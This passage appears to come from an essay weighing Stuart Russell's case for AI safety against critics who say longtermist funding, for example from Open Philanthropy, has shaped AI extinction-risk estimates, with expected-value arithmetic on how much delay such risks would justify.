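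Russell's question of how to keep power "forever" over more powerful entities seems to be the only part of his usual formula that reaches beyond people now alive. If people had a one in a thousand chance of losing control each year, they would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it for 50 years but only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a thousand. Someone who cared only about people now alive might accept those odds, while someone who gave full weight to people in the year 3000 would want much better ones. Russell never draws a conclusion from this difference. He uses "forever" to describe how hard the engineering problem is, and he appeals to people who would like to survive the next few decades.

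### What a funder can explain

Reviewers and critics of the lectures mostly don't treat Russell as a longtermist. Prospect's reviewer thought he avoided both excessive optimism and prophecies of doom. Scott, the sharpest of these critics, says Russell's campaign against autonomous weapons makes him partial.

Still, Russell has many connections to people who do worry about the very distant future. Bostrom was in the audience for the first lecture, and the book uses several of his ideas. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge hosted a talk by Russell in 2015 (Krakovna, 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*). Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has funded his centre at Berkeley. A reader persuaded by Gebru and Torres could reasonably wonder whether Russell is making their opponents' case in more acceptable language.

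The history doesn't fit this very well. Turing and Wiener gave warnings much earlier, and Russell gave his own Dulwich talk the year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Air Mail's *The View from Here* says that Russell has called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and offered a fairly simple remedy, since the 1990s. This is too generous. His 1995 textbook contained no firm conclusion about the danger, and when ERR's interviewer asked whether he regretted not making safety central to the textbook by 2010, he replied that he could have done so in 1994. He may well owe Bostrom a good deal for how he now puts the argument.

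Even a large debt wouldn't show that the argument depends on Bostrom's premise. A church may pay for a hospital because it believes in immortal souls, but a surgeon there can explain without mentioning souls why a patient needs her appendix out, and an atheist can check the explanation. The church's beliefs help to explain why the town has a hospital rather than a theatre. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's concerns may help to explain why Berkeley has a centre for controlling superintelligent machines, and why that subject gets money that might have gone to research on biased hiring software.

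Critics can reply that the surgeon's patients can see whether they recover, whereas nobody can yet check how likely AI is to kill everyone. The case based on living people depends heavily on that probability. Someone who cares about 10^58 future lives will fund research on even a tiny risk, and the researchers most eager to take the money will tend to be those who think the risk is large. After some years, the public will hear mainly from them. The argument would then not mention future generations, but concern for them would have influenced the estimates it relies on.

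Russell has answered a cruder suspicion, that company bosses talk about extinction to raise their share prices. He told NDTV that Sam Altman was already warning about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that Turing owned no technology stocks. This answer addresses financial motives but not the critics' point about who gets funded and heard. Russell himself relies on estimates from the heads of AI companies, who he says put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent. They aren't a random sample of people who understand AI, and some of them have spent years around the movements that Gebru and Torres describe.

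If critics are right that funding has inflated estimates of the risk a hundredfold, they have a serious objection to the barrier Russell now wants, but not to the research he proposed in 2019. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 10 per cent, the expected number of deaths among people now alive falls from 800 million to eight million, which still justifies a lot of safety research. But a barrier could also delay safe AI, which on the earlier assumption would prevent all deaths. Removing a 10 per cent risk could justify a delay of more than a decade, even counting only people now alive, while removing a 0.1 per cent risk would justify only about seven weeks.
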